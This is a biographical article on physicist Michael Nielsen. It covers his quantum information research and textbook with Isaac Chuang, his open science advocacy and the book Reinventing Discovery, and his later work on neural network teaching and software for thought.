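# Michael Nielsen: physicist, open science advocate and writer on science and AI

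## Quantum information: training, research and the textbook with Isaac Chuang, 1992–2007

Michael Nielsen (born 4 January 1974) is an Australian-born physicist and writer who lives in San Francisco. He helped found quantum information science, the study of how quantum systems store, send and process information, and wrote its standard textbook with Isaac Chuang. From 1992 to 2007 he worked on quantum computing, mostly at the University of Queensland and in the United States, and finally at the Perimeter Institute in Canada. In 2008 he left a tenured post there to argue full-time for open science, the practice of sharing papers, data, code and ideas early and freely. In 2015 he went to the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers in New York, and later held fellowships at Y Combinator Research and the Astera Institute in the San Francisco Bay Area. In those years he worked on software that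 helps people think and on metascience, the study and deliberate improvement of the institutions of science. Since 2023 he has written at length about the danger that artificial superintelligence may pose to humanity.

### Qubits and entanglement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit is a quantum system with two levels, such as the spin of an atomic nucleus, and its state is a weighted combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |α|² + |β|² = 1. A measurement gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and leaves the qubit in the corresponding state, |0⟩ or |1⟩. One measurement therefore cannot reveal the weights α and β, and repeating it on the same qubit only gives the same result.

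Nielsen wrote his undergraduate thesis on the Bell inequalities, which limit how closely measurements of two objects can agree if the objects carry their answers with them from the start. Two entangled qubits can share a state such as (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, in which measuring either qubit gives a random answer but the two answers always agree. A pair of gloves in two sealed boxes would show the same kind of correlation. But if the experimenters vary what they measure, the qubits' results can agree more often than a Bell inequality allows, which the gloves' never could.

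### From Queensland to New Mexico

Nielsen came to quantum information through a second-year quantum mechanics course that Gerard Milburn taught at Queensland in 1992. He told David Zierler (2022), in the interview *Michael Nielsen*, that he was 18 and a few weeks into the course when he shyly asked Milburn for something more to read. Milburn gave him between 500 and 1,000 pages of photocopies, including papers by David Deutsch and Richard Feynman on quantum computing and by Charles Bennett on reversible computing. Peter Shor's factoring algorithm, which persuaded many people that quantum computers would matter, came two years later, and before then other physicists often asked Nielsen whether this was physics at all. Deutsch's paper interested him most. He read it as an inquiry into what a computer is, as a thing in nature, and he has never cared much about the possible uses of quantum computers.

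Milburn also picked Nielsen's next step, and Nielsen went to the University of New Mexico as a Fulbright Scholar to work with Carlton Caves. Ben Schumacher, who coined the word "qubit", was visiting Caves's group on sabbatical, and Nielsen took up his questions about how far one quantum resource can be converted into another and how to protect quantum information from noise. Nielsen's dissertation, *Quantum Information Theory* (1998), collects results of this kind, including bounds on how much information a noisy quantum channel can carry and an analysis of the thermodynamic cost of correcting errors. He later described it as a grab bag of problems he could solve. According to Astera's page *Michael Nielsen*, his PhD was among the first in the field.

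Nielsen's own "about" page lists his institutions in the order New Mexico, Los Alamos, Caltech, Queensland, Perimeter. His 1998 paper on teleportation gives Los Alamos National Laboratory and New Mexico as his addresses, and his 1999 paper on entanglement gives Caltech, where he held the Tolman Prize Fellowship. Some online biographies wrongly place Los Alamos and Caltech within his later Federation Fellowship, which the Australian Research Council awarded him in 2004, after his return to Queensland.

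### Teleportation in a molecule

Bennett and five co-authors proposed quantum teleportation in 1993. Alice holds a qubit in a state she does not know, and she and Bb each hold half of an entangled pair. She measures her two qubits jointly, gets one of four possible results, and tells Bob which. The result determines which of four fixed operations Bob applies to his qubit. His qubit then has the original state, and Alice's no longer does. Teleportation does not send information faster than light, because Bob has to wait for Alice's message.

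Earlier optical experiments had omitted Bob's operation and checked afterwards that the data were consistent with it. Nielsen, Knill and Laflamme included the operation in *Complete quantum teleportation by nuclear magnetic resonance* (1998). They used two carbon nuclei and a hydrogen nucleus in molecules of liquid trichloroethylene as qubits, and moved the state of one carbon to the hydrogen, a few angstroms away. Magnetic resonance gives only averages over many molecules, so they could not make Alice's measurement directly. They used radio pulses to rotate the carbons so that the four possible results corresponded to 00, 01, 10 and 11, then let natural noise scramble the carbons for up to a second or so, which has the same effect as a measurement that nobody reads.

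For short delays, the fidelity of the transfer was well above 0.5, the value for perfect classical transmission. The state then faded over about 2.6 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds when the team left it on the carbon, as expected if it had really moved. The National Security Agency and the Office of Naval Research supported the work, and *Science* named it one of its ten breakthroughs of 1998. However, the review *NMR Quantum Computation* extends its general doubts about entangled states in magnetic resonance to teleportation, and calls the optical versions "rather more convincing".

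### The theorem on entanglement

At Caltech, Nielsen turned to the question of how entanglement can be used. Alice and Bob, in separate laboratories, share a pure state, meaning one about which nothing is left to know. Each may do anything to their own half, and they may telephone each other as often as they like, but no quantum particle passes between them. Physicists call these rules local operations and classical communication, or LOCC. Nielsen asked which other states Alice and Bob can reach with certainty under these rules.

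Nielsen, in *Conditions for a class of entanglement transformations* (1999), gave a complete answer. It starts from a standard fact, the Schmidt decomposition. With a suitable choice of basis on each side, any shared pure state takes the form

√λ₁ |1⟩|1⟩ + √λ₂ |2⟩|2⟩ + … + √λ_d |d⟩|d⟩,

where the λ's are non-negative and add up to 1. The square roots are the Schmidt coefficients, so the λ's are the squared Schmidt coefficients. They are also probabilities: if Alice and Bob both measure in this basis they get the same answer, and it is answer *i* with probability λᵢ. The list (1, 0) means no entanglement at all, while (0.5, 0.5) is the most that two qubits can have. Two states with the same list are interchangeable, since local rotations turn one into the other.

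The second ingredient is majorization, a mathematical ordering of lists of probabilities by how evenly they are spread. List *y* majorizes list *x*, written *x* ≺ *y*, if the two lists have the same sum and, when both are sorted from largest to smallest, no running total of *x* is larger than the matching total of *y*. Howard Barnum, a fellow student in Caves's group, had introduced Nielsen to the idea, which mathematicians and economists had developed long before for other purposes.

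The theorem is that Alice and Bob can turn |ψ⟩ into |φ⟩ with certainty by LOCC if and only if λ_ψ ≺ λ_φ. They can only go from a more even list to a less even one.

| Squared Schmidt coefficients | Largest entry | Two largest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | – |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | 1 | – |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Going from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) is possible because 0.5 ≤ 0.8 and both lists total 1 after the second entry. The reverse is impossible because 0.8 is greater than 0.5. In the two longer lists, an example from the paper, the first list's running total is smaller after one entry (0.5 against 0.6) but larger after two (0.9 against 0.8). Neither list majorizes the other, so local work and telephoning cannot convert either state into the other with certainty. Nielsen called such states incomparable.

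The possible conversion is easy. Alice makes a measurement with two outcomes. One multiplies her |0⟩ term by √0.8 and her |1⟩ term by √0.2, and the other swaps these factors. Starting from (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, the first outcome leaves the target state, √0.8|00⟩ + √0.2|11⟩. The second leaves the same state with 0 and 1 swapped. Alice sends Bob one bit to tell him which outcome she got, and if it was the second, they both flip their qubits. For longer lists, Nielsen used a known result: whenever *x* ≺ *y*, *y* can be turned into *x* in at most *d* − 1 steps, each of which averages two entries. Each averaging step, run backwards, becomes a measurement like Alice's.

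To show that nothing else is possible, he started from Hoi-Kwong Lo and Sandu Popescu's result that any protocol, however many messages it involves, can be reduced to one measurement by Alice, one message, and one operation by Bob. If every outcome has to end in |φ⟩, a short calculation shows that Alice's half of the original state is a mixture of rotated copies of her half of the final state. Mixing can flatten a list of probabilities but never sharpen it, so the original state's list must be at least as flat as the final state's.

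Physicists already measured the entanglement of a pure state by a single number, the entropy of its list. Bennett and colleagues had shown that this number determines which conversions are possible when Alice and Bob hold a very large supply of identical copies. Nielsen's result showed that it isn't enough for a single copy. A state with the list (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) can't be converted into one with (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), even though its entropy is slightly higher, about 1.37 bits compared with 1.36. Nielsen concluded that there are different types of entanglement even between two parties, and he conjectured that for large systems almost every pair of states is incomparable.

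*Statistics of Entanglement Transformation with Hierarchies among Catalysts* (2022) notes that incomparable states, which can't be converted into each other with certainty, can still be converted with some probability. Guifré Vidal found a formula for the highest possible probability, as *Probabilistic pure state conversion on the majorization lattice* (2023) recounts. The formula compares the sums of the smallest entries. For the incomparable pair above, it gives a 50% chance of converting (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and an 80% chance of the reverse.

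Specialists took up the theorem quickly. The Horodeckis call it seminal in their review *Quantum entanglement*, and *Foundations of quantum theory and quantum information applications* describes the problem of exact conversion between two-party pure states as basically closed. That problem excludes approximate conversion, mixed states, and states shared among three or more parties. Nielsen himself listed the last two as open problems.

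### "Quantum Computation and Quantum Information"

Nielsen also wrote while at Caltech, "far too hard" by his own account. In the second half of 1996, almost everyone in the small field had passed through a six-month workshop in Santa Barbara. Nielsen and Chuang, who was then finishing a doctorate at Stanford, stayed longest and often had lunch together. They developed quantum process tomography, a way to determine by experiment exactly what a quantum device does to its input, and a method of applying a quantum gate by teleportation. Nielsen had been toying with the idea of a textbook for a year or two. That winter Simon Capelin, an editor at Cambridge University Press who was visiting Stanford, saw Chuang's thesis and asked if he would like to turn it into a book. A day or two later, in a Borders bookstore, Chuang asked Nielsen to write a book with him instead.

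Cambridge University Press published *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* in 2000, at nearly 700 pages. Readers call it "Mike and Ike", after the sweets. It begins with a chapter each on quantum mechanics and computer science for readers new to one or both. It then covers quantum circuits, the Fourier transform behind Shor's algorithm, and quantum search, with one chapter on how one might build a quantum computer. The last five chapters cover noise, error correction and information theory.

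Lov Grover, who discovered the quantum search algorithm, reviewed the book in 2002 and called it the bible of the field. He also recalled a postdoc's complaint that it was too elementary because it did not even assume that the reader knew quantum mechanics. The book was indeed designed that way. People entering the field in the late 1990s came from physics or computer science and rarely knew both, so a book that assumed knowledge of either would have been unsuitable for half of them. In the interview with Zierler, Nielsen attributes the book's success mostly to lucky timing, since the basic ideas settled in the mid-to-late 1990s, just as he and Chuang were writing, and the same book two years earlier would have been the wrong one. He also credits their shared taste for the broad view.

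Google Scholar listed more than 58,000 citations of the textbook by December 2024, up from the 50,000 or so that Nielsen mentioned in October 2022. Based on his own readings of Google Scholar, he ranks it among the ten most cited physics books of all time on his "about" page, which uses figures from March 2012, and among the ten most cited works of any kind in physics in *Biographical Background* (2020). In 2019 he reused some of the book's material in Quantum Country, an online introduction to the subject.

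### Light, clusters and geometry at Queensland

Nielsen would have preferred to stay in the United States, but his Fulbright visa required him to return to Australia for one and a half to two years. Academic jobs in quantum information were also scarce at the end of the 1990s; Nielsen called the situation "grim". At the University of Queensland, however, Milburn and Halina Rubinsztein-Dunlop were building up the field, which went from one faculty member to eight or nine within a few years. Nielsen arrived there as a postdoc, soon became a professor, and co-founded a group that grew to roughly 30 people.

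From about 2003 Nielsen spent half his time on computing with light. Photons hold quantum information well but barely interact, which makes it hard to build a gate in which one qubit affects another. In 2001 Emanuel Knill, Raymond Laflamme and Milburn showed how to build such gates with mirrors, photon sources and detectors, using a technique developed from the gate teleportation that Nielsen and Chuang had found in 1996 and almost not published. But their gates fail at random, and a failure partway through damages the calculation. They dealt with this by adding layers of error correction, which required a lot of equipment.

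Robert Raussendorf and Hans Briegel had meanwhile proposed a different kind of quantum computer. It first prepares a cluster state, a large entangled grid of qubits, and then computes by measuring the qubits one at a time, with each measurement chosen based on earlier results. Nielsen saw in *Optical quantum computation using cluster states* (2004) that the unreliable gates suit this scheme, because they are used only to build the grid, where a failure loses one qubit. If the gates work two times in three, an attempt to attach a qubit by one bond adds a qubit with probability 2/3 and loses one with probability 1/3, an average gain of 1/3 of a qubit. Attaching a qubit by two bonds needs two successes in a row and loses 1/9 of a qubit on average. Alternating the two therefore still grows the grid, by an average of at least 2/9 of a qubit per pair of attempts.

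In 2022 Nielsen recalled that the newer scheme had cut the number of optical elements per gate from hundreds of millions or billions to a few hundred, a saving of very roughly a million-fold. In his 2004 paper, however, he estimated that the older scheme needed tens of thousands of elements for an entangling gate that works 95% of the time, which makes the saving about a hundredfold. On the count he thought fairest, which also includes the elements for single-qubit operations in the total for entangling gates, the saving is about thirtyfold. The older scheme needs more elements for success rates above 95%, and a long calculation would require much higher rates, so he may have been remembering that comparison, though the paper gives no figure for it. Even a hundredfold saving was significant. According to *Optical Quantum Computing* (2008), many people had thought the whole approach impractical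 because the older scheme needed more than 10,000 entangled photon pairs for one such gate.

Nielsen claims "the discovery and early development" of the optical cluster-state approach, but *Optical Quantum Computation* (2011) credits Nadav Yoran and Benni Reznik with first suggesting, in 2003, that measurement-based computing could reduce the resources needed for optical quantum computing. It credits Nielsen with adapting the full cluster-state model. In his paper, Nielsen acknowledges their work and estimates that their scheme needs two or three times as many elements as his.

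In *Resource-efficient linear optical quantum computation*, Dan Browne and Terry Rudolph called Nielsen's scheme the most efficient so far and presented a more efficient one. They replaced his gates with "fusion", a simpler measurement that joins two pieces of cluster and works half the time. Nielsen and two colleagues then calculated how much noise such a machine could tolerate. Their 2006 paper, summarized in *Projects timeline*, set demanding limits: photon loss below 0.3% and random errors below 0.01%.

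Rudolph later founded the company PsiQuantum with Jeremy O'Brien, a former Queensland postdoc, to build an optical quantum computer. In 2022, Nielsen described its plans as "the far descendants" of these ideas and guessed that it had one or two hundred staff. Fusion has also become a model of computing in its own right. *Fusion for High-Dimensional Linear Optical Quantum Computing with Improved Success Probability* (2025) explains a version in which the machine makes small entangled states of fixed size and computes through the fusions between them. In March 2024, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Michael Nielsen on Collaboration, Quantum Computing, and Civilization's Fragility*, Nielsen told Tyler Cowen that progress in quantum computing in general was very impressive and the problem "definitely not solved".

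Nielsen's other project at Queensland used geometry to study how short a quantum program can be. Programmers of quantum computers build an operation from separate gates, with no indication from the gates themselves of whether they are approaching the shortest program. Nielsen wanted a smooth version of this problem. He treated every operation on *n* qubits as a point in a curved space of very many dimensions, with "do nothing" as the starting point. A computation is then a path through the space, and distance can be defined so that moves acting on many qubits at once count as longer. In a 2005 paper he showed that the length of the shortest path sets a minimum on the number of gates. The method was attractive because shortest paths obey an equation in which the initial direction and the curvature of the space determine the rest of the path. Mark Dowling and Nielsen derived that equation in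 2006. They also found that computing the distances is inherently hard for a classical computer, which limits the method as a practical way of finding short programs.

Nielsen left physics for open science not long after moving to Perimeter in 2007. He regretted giving up this work and expected the ideas to be forgotten. Six or seven years later, he says, Leonard Susskind of Stanford wrote to say he was using the ideas to study black holes, where the length of the shortest path measures computational complexity. When Zierler asked whether this would bring physics closer to a theory of quantum gravity, Nielsen said the question was far beyond his expertise.

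## Leaving a tenured post for open science, 2007–2015

Nielsen's interest in open science was older than his interest in quantum computing. As a teenager in the late 1980s he read Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* and *The Third Wave*. He told Zierler he was struck by the idea that computer networks would change how people build knowledge together. From the early 2000s he took part in discussions of open science alongside his physics.

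He also disliked how universities judged scientists. When he joined the Queensland faculty, he was shocked that many people there treated grant income as a measure of scientific success. He pointed out that nobody thinks Einstein was important because he raised a lot of grant money. Good mentors shielded him from much of this, but he left for Perimeter hoping for a better environment.

### The year at Perimeter

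Perimeter Institute announced that Nielsen would join its faculty in May 2007. He went largely because he admired how Howard Burton, the founding director, had set it up. At a 9 a.m. meeting on Nielsen's first day, the staff learned that Burton was no longer running the institute. The institute reported his departure in *PI's Founding Executive Director Seeks New Challenges* (2007), and Physics World's *Director quits Canadian theory institute* (2007) attributes it to failed talks over a new contract. The news made Nielsen think hard about what he wanted to work on. He says he hadn't arrived planning to change fields, though his list of works shows that by August he was blogging about "micropublication", research funding and Garry Kasparov's chess game against the internet.

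Nielsen announced his change of field on 28 September 2007. In *Changing fields* (Nielsen, 2007), he wrote that after 12 years of work on quantum information he could contribute more elsewhere, and that he would now develop new tools for scientific collaboration and publication. Quantum computing had grown from a handful of people into one of the hottest fields in physics, so it seemed to him a good time to leave.

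In 2022 he estimated that a few hundred people had been working full-time on quantum theory and "arguably zero" on open science. The zero depends on a broad definition of open science, since by his own account others were already working on open access to papers and on open data. But his argument also holds for a small number, because an extra person probably adds more to a problem with very few people working on it than to an equally important one with hundreds of able people. He also admits that he likes working where he feels more on his own.

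Nielsen stayed at Perimeter after the announcement, until June 2008 according to Physics World's *Blog life* (2008), which is why some accounts date his exit to 2007 and others to 2008. Perimeter had offered him a tenure contract in 2007 that required him to work full-time on theoretical physics. In *The future*, Nielsen reported that after "some extended discussion" the institute would not support his new interests as a tenured faculty member, and that he had resigned. He gave up tenure, but he could not have kept it and changed subject. Nielsen (2026), in *Developing creative identity*, describes the choice as leaving or working on more conventional topics.

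Most of the physicists who replied to "Changing fields" wished him well. One newcomer couldn't see why anyone would leave quantum computing at the peak of their productivity, and Nielsen answered that open science was more fun for him and more valuable. He suspects quite a few colleagues thought he was making a bad decision, but nobody really tried to talk him out of it.

No institution funded him for the next few years. He stayed in Waterloo and then the Toronto area, living mostly on savings with a very small amount of consulting, which he found "quite unpleasant" and very stressful. He had no colleagues, even in neighbouring subjects. He had also lost the ready-made account that physics had given him of what good work is and why it matters. He tried calling himself an open science activist, a metascientist, a philosopher of science, even an economist, but none of these felt right. It took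 him years to explain clearly, even to himself, why the work was important.

### From missing tools to missing rewards

In September 2007 Nielsen thought science lacked tools. Linux and Wikipedia had impressed him, and building software was a concrete task that one person could start. When a colleague commented on the announcement that scientists might also need to change their "figures of merit", Nielsen agreed, but expected new media formats to make new methods of assessment possible.

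By the following summer, he no longer expected new tools to change scientific culture by themselves. In *The Future of Science*, Nielsen (2008) argued that online science projects went wrong by treating cultural change as an afterthought. He cited good tools that scientists had ignored. *Nature* had tried open comments on papers under review in 2006, but received few, and most of those lacked technical substance. A site called Science Advisor had 1,139 members and 1,008 reviews. Amazon had about 1,500 reviews of Pokémon products, more than all the scientific comment sites he listed combined. Scientists wanted to read comments on papers, but writing them took time away from writing papers and grant applications, and a critical comment might offend someone who could later be an anonymous referee of their work.

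Nielsen found a precedent in the seventeenth century. When Galileo saw odd bumps on either side of Saturn, he sent colleagues including Kepler an anagram of the discovery. If one of them later saw the same thing, Galileo could unscramble the letters to prove he had been first, and meanwhile nobody could build on his work. Robert Hooke did the same with his law of springs in 1676. Secrecy made sense when discoverers gained little by sharing. This changed because governments and other patrons began to fund science and reward people who published, a shift that took many decades after the first journals appeared in 1665. Nielsen took much of this history from the economist Paul David.

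Nielsen argues that rewarding scientists for journal articles now discourages them from sharing what they know in other ways. He remembers someone who answered questions on MathOverflow, a site for mathematicians, and thought they should have been doing "real work" instead. Those answers may well have added more to mathematics than papers would have, but hiring committees count papers and don't know how to assess answers on a website.

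### "Reinventing Discovery"

Nielsen spent the next three years turning this into a book, *Reinventing Discovery*, which Princeton University Press published in October 2011. The first half explains how online groups can solve problems that their members can't solve alone.

Expertise is very finely divided. A researcher may be stuck for weeks on a step that a stranger could do in an hour, because the stranger happens to know that one small thing. Nielsen calls this microexpertise. *The dream of open science* (Durrani, 2012) describes an example from his book of how it might be used. Software sifts millions of overnight requests for help and shows each scientist ten. Among hers, a theorist in California finds a question from Hungary about particles diffusing on a lattice, which is exactly her subject. Expert attention is scarce, and a good online system directs it to where it is most useful.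 Such meetings already happen by luck in corridors, and Nielsen wants to bring them about on purpose, which he calls "designed serendipity".

More people bring more microexpertise, but also more noise. The groups that cope best split a problem into parts that people can work on independently, and they accept very small contributions. In a review of *Reinventing Discovery*, Ehrenberg points out that the most common edit to a Wikipedia article changes one line, as does a typical contribution to Linux.

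None of this works unless the members can recognize a good contribution. Nielsen says they need a "shared praxis", a common body of knowledge and methods for settling disagreements. Chess players, programmers and mathematicians have one, but political debaters mostly don't, so adding people to a debate just prolongs the argument. He draws on the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus, who gave members of small groups different facts about election candidates. The groups talked mainly about the facts everyone already had, and often missed the candidate whom their combined information favoured.

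Kasparov's 1999 game against the World Team shows both the strength and the weakness of such groups. Anyone could vote on the team's moves, one every 24 hours, and some 50,000 people from 75 countries took part. Kasparov could have beaten almost any of them individually. Yet, as Nielsen recounts in *Kasparov versus the World*, he often couldn't tell who was winning, and he said he had put more energy into this game than into any other. Voting alone can't explain why the team was so hard to beat. Its tenth move was new to chess and came from Irina Krush, a 15-year-old official adviser to the team who knew the position unusually well. Other players could check her analysis in public, and enough of them saw that it was good. Vogt (2012), reviewing *Reinventing Discovery* for *Physics Today*, notes that somebody had compromised the voting system by move 51, and that the move it produced gave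 Kasparov an advantage he turned into a win 11 moves later.

### The Polymath Project

Nielsen's best example from research is the Polymath Project, which the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers started on his blog in early 2009. Gowers wanted a new, more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Nielsen hosted the project's wiki and wrote about the project with Gowers in *Nature* that October.

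The theorem is about the 3ⁿ strings of length *n* made from the digits 1, 2 and 3. A pattern is a string with at least one blank, and filling every blank with 1, then with 2, then with 3 gives a set of three strings called a "line". For *n* = 2, the pattern 1_ gives the line 11, 12, 13, and the pattern _ _ gives 11, 22, 33. The question is how many strings you can choose without choosing a complete line.

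| Length *n* | Strings in all | Most without a line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| 3 | 27 | 18 | 67% |
| 4 | 81 | 52 | 64% |
| 5 | 243 | 150 | 62% |

For *n* = 2, at least three strings must be left out to break all seven lines, for example 11, 23 and 32. By the theorem, the largest share of strings that can be kept without a complete line falls towards zero as *n* grows, though it may fall slowly at first.

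The work divided well between two blogs. Participants on Gowers's blog worked on the general proof, while those on Terence Tao's worked out exact values for small *n*, like those in the table. People posted half-formed ideas they would normally have kept to themselves, and others corrected or extended them within hours. After 37 days and contributions from 27 people, Gowers announced that they had very probably succeeded.

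The project is only limited evidence for open science in general. Mathematicians agree unusually well on what counts as a proof, and nobody needed a laboratory. Gowers and Tao also already had Fields Medals, so they had less to lose than a postdoc by giving ideas away.

### Why scientists hold back, and what might change it

The second half of the book deals with that postdoc. Someone who shares data or a promising idea may help a rival publish the next paper and get the job. Science would gain if everybody shared, but the first to do so would bear the disadvantage alone. Building tools that help scientists share can also earn little prestige. A well-known physicist told Nielsen that Paul Ginsparg, who built the preprint server that physicists use every day, had "wasted his talent" on something like garbage collecting.

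The Human Genome Project showed one way to get scientists to share data. Under the Bermuda Principles of the mid-1990s, its laboratories released sequences longer than about 1,000 base pairs within roughly 24 hours. No laboratory had to go first, because the rule bound them all. Nielsen concluded that funding agencies have the most power to create such rules. He joked that if they required applicants to dance a jig downtown, the streets would soon fill with dancing professors. He also wanted a bottom-up change, in which scientists could cite data as they cite papers, so that sharing it would count towards a career. His model was particle physics, where a respected citation service at Stanford had begun to count citations of preprints, so that physicists could get credit for them. He thought the whole change might take 50 years.

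### Reviews

Reviewing the book in *Nature Physics*, Timo Hannay wrote that nobody had yet made a fuller or more persuasive argument for using the internet to change how scientists work. The *Financial Times* review called it the most compelling manifesto yet for networked science, and the newspaper named it one of the best books of 2011.

The sharpest objections came from physicists and physics magazines. Sabine Hossenfelder, who had organized a conference with Nielsen at Perimeter, called the book brilliant on her blog, Backreaction (2012), but worried that too much exchange damages originality. Nielsen had already called this problem "serious but not insurmountable" in the book and suggested software to filter what scientists receive. Hossenfelder thought this would work about as well as telling people to buy less food works against obesity.

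Vogt worried instead that, because universities hire and promote individuals, somebody would still have to work out who did what when a large group solved a problem. Polymath partly supports this, since its papers appeared under the collective name D. H. J. Polymath, which is of little use on a CV. But every comment on the blogs is public and carries its writer's name, so a patient committee could learn more about each person's part than from an ordinary list of authors. Vogt also thought that the book lacked a strategy and called its claims about science and society an "unsubstantiated exaggeration".

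Physics World's review likewise found the next steps vague, and complained that Nielsen never developed his idea for tracking citations of data. It also raised the question of how an open system would pay for organizing peer review, on which journals spend a good deal, much of it for papers they reject. Nielsen largely passed over this question, which has turned out to be one of the harder problems with open access.

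### His record as an advocate

Nielsen's judgment of himself is harsher than most of the reviews. "I don't think I was very good at it," he told Zierler of his five years of full-time advocacy. He likes ideas and synthesis, but not building coalitions. His example of someone who was good at advocacy is Heather Joseph, who leads the open-access coalition SPARC and has had much more effect on policy. He is proudest of turning a subject that hardly anyone was developing into a story that other people could pick up. He was very pleased when Joseph, Gowers and Peter Suber, a leading thinker on open access, responded to his writing.

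In a 2020 biographical note, Nielsen had put it more strongly, writing that his work and that of "a small cadre" of others helped make open science a global issue among scientists. The two accounts are compatible if he contributed mainly by spreading the phrase and the argument, as he had set out to do in his talks, his op-eds and the book. Such an effect is hard to measure.

In April 2008 the US National Institutes of Health began requiring papers from research it funded to be free to read after a delay of up to a year. Nielsen compared this to storming the Bastille. In August 2022 the White House science office told all federal agencies to end such delays and open up the underlying data by the end of 2025. Nielsen was surprised by the level of government interest and claimed only "a tiny little role" in it. The NIH has applied its version of the policy to papers accepted since July 2025.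 That same month, amid continuing argument about who should pay for publication, it announced plans to cap the fees its grants can cover.

These rules rely on the power of funders, much as the book recommended, but Nielsen has mixed feelings about them. He now calls central mandates a last resort. If a funder requires everyone to share data on one platform, scientists may still be stuck with it 30 years later, and he would prefer a working market in which better tools replace older ones. The mandates also cover only papers and data. They don't give mathematicians credit for answering questions on MathOverflow, and that lack of credit was the problem that had changed Nielsen's mind about tools.

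From about 2013, Nielsen limited himself to practising open science in his own work, sharing it early and building tools in public. By 2015 he thought the movement had enough momentum to continue without his advocacy, and he went back to research full-time.

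## Research fellowships: neural networks, tools for thought and metascience, 2011–2022

Nielsen could return to research in 2015 because several organizations in turn paid him to follow his own interests. The first was the Recurse Center, which gives programmers about three months away from their jobs to write whatever code they like. Nielsen knew the people who ran it, and they invited him for a year. He wanted to build software that helps people think and create, and he was new to that kind of work. He told Zierler that he usually needs about three years to get up to speed in a new area, and that during the first year he felt slow and "terrible at this".

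Y Combinator, a firm that invests in startups, was meanwhile setting up a non-profit arm for open-ended basic research. Nielsen had been talking about research with Sam Altman, who then ran the firm, and in 2016 he moved to San Francisco to join. He kept the same subject but had more colleagues and more security. He left in 2019, spent a year at a media studio, and then went to the Astera Institute, where he was a research fellow by October 2022. Seemay Chou and Jed McCaleb, the creator of the cryptocurrencies Ripple and Stellar, founded Astera in 2020 for ideas with "no clear home" in markets, institutions or funding systems. In June 2026 Astera's page on Nielsen listed him as "Resident Emeritus", though in November his own homepage, *Michael Nielsen's notebook*, still gave his title as research fellow.

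Nielsen says these places came much closer than universities to the popular picture of academic life, in which people are free to think. They suited him because he likes subjects that existing institutions don't yet recognize. But his freedom now depended on a few technology founders who happened to like his work, and few other researchers could do the same.

### "Neural Networks and Deep Learning"

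Nielsen's most widely read work of this period is *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, a free online textbook that he began before the fellowships and wrote between 2011 and 2015. He put the first chapter online in November 2013 and, in the announcement, asked readers to help crowdfund the rest.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, each of which adds up the numbers it receives, weighting some more heavily than others, and passes on a result. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these weights by adjusting them gradually until the network gets most of a large set of examples right.

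The book teaches through one problem, recognizing handwritten digits. People do this easily, but a rule such as "a 9 has a loop at the top" soon runs into many exceptions. In the first chapter, *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, Nielsen builds a 74-line program that uses no specialist libraries and recognizes more than 96% of digits correctly. He raises its accuracy to over 99% in later chapters.

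He starts with the perceptron, a unit from the 1950s that outputs 1 if its weighted inputs add up to more than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. His example is deciding whether to go to a cheese festival. Good weather has a weight of 6, while a willing partner and nearby public transport have a weight of 2 each. With a threshold of 5, you go exactly when the weather is good, because the other two weights add up to only 4. With a threshold of 3, you also go in bad weather if your partner is coming and the festival is near public transport.

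Perceptrons are hard to train, because a tiny change in a weight usually does nothing and occasionally flips the output from 0 to 1. Nielsen therefore replaces them with sigmoid units, whose output is

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where z is the weighted sum minus the threshold. In good weather with no partner and no transport, z = 6 − 5 = 1 and the output is about 0.73. If the threshold falls from 5 to 4.9, a perceptron still outputs 1, but the sigmoid unit's output rises to about 0.75. Small adjustments now have small, predictable effects, so a program can work out which ones bring the answer closer to the right one, make them, and repeat.

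In his 2020 biographical note, Nielsen reported that the book had more than 2,000 citations and that over 5 million people in 232 countries had opened it. The second figure includes people who didn't finish the book, and the count of countries must include territories, since there are only about 200 states. The book clearly reached beginners. The mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, in *But what is a Neural Network?*, recommends it to viewers who want more depth. *My Path to Machine Learning* describes how a programmer started with the book in 2016 to understand the Go program AlphaGo, and found it excellent but already old compared with the state of the art. Another reader, who had to learn Python to follow it, got Nielsen's permission to rewrite it in the language R.

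When introducing Nielsen, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that Chris Olah and Greg Brockman both credit the book with getting them into the field. Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, studies the inner workings of neural networks, and Brockman is a co-founder of OpenAI. In November 2026 Nielsen took the book down because he no longer wanted to help train people for work he had come to think dangerous.

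Nielsen told Zierler that deep learning was "just a hobby, albeit a fairly serious hobby", and that he had written the book by accident. He had gathered some friends to discuss the subject, given short lectures and written notes, which grew. The word "hobby" understates his work on the book. On an earlier version of his website, he described taking a sabbatical to write it, and on his current homepage he puts the work at thousands of hours. The word fairly describes his research in AI, which consists mostly of notes and small experiments. He told Devon Zuegel, in *Michael Nielsen on visualizations, biological systems, and making a new science*, that he had never seriously worked on AI, but would now and then take a week to play with a question he couldn't find answered in any paper.

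### Software that changes how people think

In the 1960s and 1970s Douglas Engelbart, Ivan Sutherland and Alan Kay designed computers as aids to human thought, and much of the modern user interface comes from their work. Nielsen wanted to continue that work. His first prototype, in February 2016, let people explore linear algebra by manipulating objects on a screen. *Projects timeline* compares the prototype to Photoshop. Nielsen used it to rediscover a standard theorem about matrices.

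In 2017 Nielsen and Shan Carter published *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, which presents a tool for designing typefaces. The tool uses a neural network that was trained on many fonts and has, in effect, learned how fonts vary. A user can drag in example fonts with serifs to define an "add serifs" operation, then apply it to any other font. Carter and Nielsen argued that AI could give people new operations to think with, as well as finished answers. The paper appeared in *Distill*, an interactive machine learning journal that Nielsen had helped researchers at Google to start. *Distill* stopped publishing regularly in 2021, when its volunteer editors were worn out.

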